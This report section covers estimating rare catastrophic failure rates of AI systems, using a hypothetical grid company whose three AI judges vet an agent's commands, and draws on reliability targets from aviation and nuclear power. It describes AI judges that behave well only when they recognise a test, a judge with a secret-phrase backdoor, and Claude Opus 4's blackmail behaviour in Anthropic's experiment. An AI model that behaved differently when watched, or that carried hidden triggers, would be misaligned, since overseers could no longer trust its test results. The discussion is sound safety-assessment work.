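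Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous mistake a safety assessor could make. The recombination method tended to estimate too high instead. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, much as a chance of one in a billion is nine successive chances of one in ten. It was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method scored best because it tended to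 overestimate.

These experiments estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens from models with one to four layers. Work on whole answers from more realistic models has not reached probabilities nearly so low. Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have needed by repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability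 for another.

Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, and extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, although testing that many before deployment would be impractical.

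| Study | What it estimated | Rarest level checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One particular next token, in models of 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a fixed request | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Jones and colleagues | The most dangerous query in a large set | 1 in 90,000 |

For realistic behaviour, the methods fall short of the one in 10 million that the grid company needs by a factor of at least 100, and usually more. The company could still use them to search for commands that all three judges wrongly approve, and to estimate the joint failure rate directly, without assuming that the judges fail independently. But failing to find such commands would not prove that none exist. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input.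 Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, though such inputs exist. A judge with a back door triggered only by a secret phrase could be just as hard to catch by searching.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in testing and in use. Jones and colleagues specifically assume that queries come from the same source in both cases, and they warn that attackers may adapt. A system that can tell testing from use breaks the assumption even when the queries match in every other way.

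Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of being malign, and a malign judge approves a dangerous command only when it believes the command is real. If a malign judge would recognise every test, the chance that the judge is malign is still 1% after a billion clean results. If it would mistake one test in 1,000 for real use, 3,000 clean results reduce that chance to about 0.05%. The n in the 3/n rule is in effect the number of tests that the judge mistook for real use, which the company doesn't know.

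Existing models can behave very differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, an assessor who saw only the runs in which Claude Opus 4 suspected a test would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than eight. If tests understated the failure rates of three judges by that factor, the product of the three rates would be about 600 times too low, even if the judges failed independently.

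Any other flaw in a shared set of tests has the same effect. If the company's simulator never produces commands based on falsified sensor data, the company will overrate all three judges, and running the simulator for longer will not help. Having separate teams write the tests should reduce the problem, but the teams may overlook the same case, just as separate teams of programmers made the same mistakes in the launch program.

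The company could make its tests harder to recognise by slipping known dangerous commands into the judges' daily work, with a hidden block to keep them from taking effect. At ten a day, it would take ten months to collect 3,000 results, enough to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. More per day would be better, but a judge might notice that dangerous commands had become strangely common. Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious approach, in which a tester defines a range of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the system could encounter in use, then estimates the chance of a catastrophic action across the whole range. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no system could satisfy it by accident. Existing methods are far from able to make such an estimate for a large model.

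### Targets in aviation, nuclear power and rail

Other industries have set targets as strict as the grid company's. The table lists some that Littlewood and Strigini give in their two articles.

| System | Highest acceptable failure probability |
|---|---|
| Civil airliner, catastrophic failure conditions | 1 in a billion per hour |
| Safety-critical processor for urban trains | 1 in a trillion per hour |
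| Protection system, Sizewell B nuclear plant | 1 in 10 million per demand |
| Protection system, proposed UK EPR nuclear plant | 1 in a billion per demand |

The aviation figure comes from a calculation that Littlewood and Rushby reproduce. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft can fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and each type of failure occurs once in a billion hours, the fleet will have about one catastrophe in its lifetime.

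The grid company's figures are similar. At 1,000 commands a day, one failure in 10 billion commands is about 4 failures per billion hours, and one dangerous command in 10 million is the same as the requirement for Sizewell B. Any target that an AI developer or regulator sets also has to state whether it applies to a query, an hour, a training run or a whole deployment. If a chatbot answered two billion queries a day, for example, a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion queries would mean two catastrophes a day.

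The older industries have not solved the problem of proof either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation requirement of one in a billion excludes software faults, and regulators judge the software mainly by how carefully its developers worked. They summarised this policy, in terms some readers called a caricature, as demanding a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody can prove it, and certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. This limit is 10,000 times higher than the requirement for the proposed EPR.

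Littlewood and Strigini argue that anyone assessing software should state both a claim and the degree of confidence in it. Some engineers reject the use of probabilities for this because they tempt people to deceive themselves, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that other writers have attributed to them, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence. If the evidence falls short, they say, people can decline to deploy the system or openly accept a weaker target, which is a political decision about acceptable risk.

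If the judges complete 30,000 representative tests without approving a dangerous command, the grid company can claim with 95% confidence that they approve fewer than one in 10,000. At one dangerous command a day, the risk that they approve at least one could be up to 3.6% a year. The regulator would have to decide whether the agent's benefits justify that risk, or whether to keep engineers in charge until the company has better evidence.
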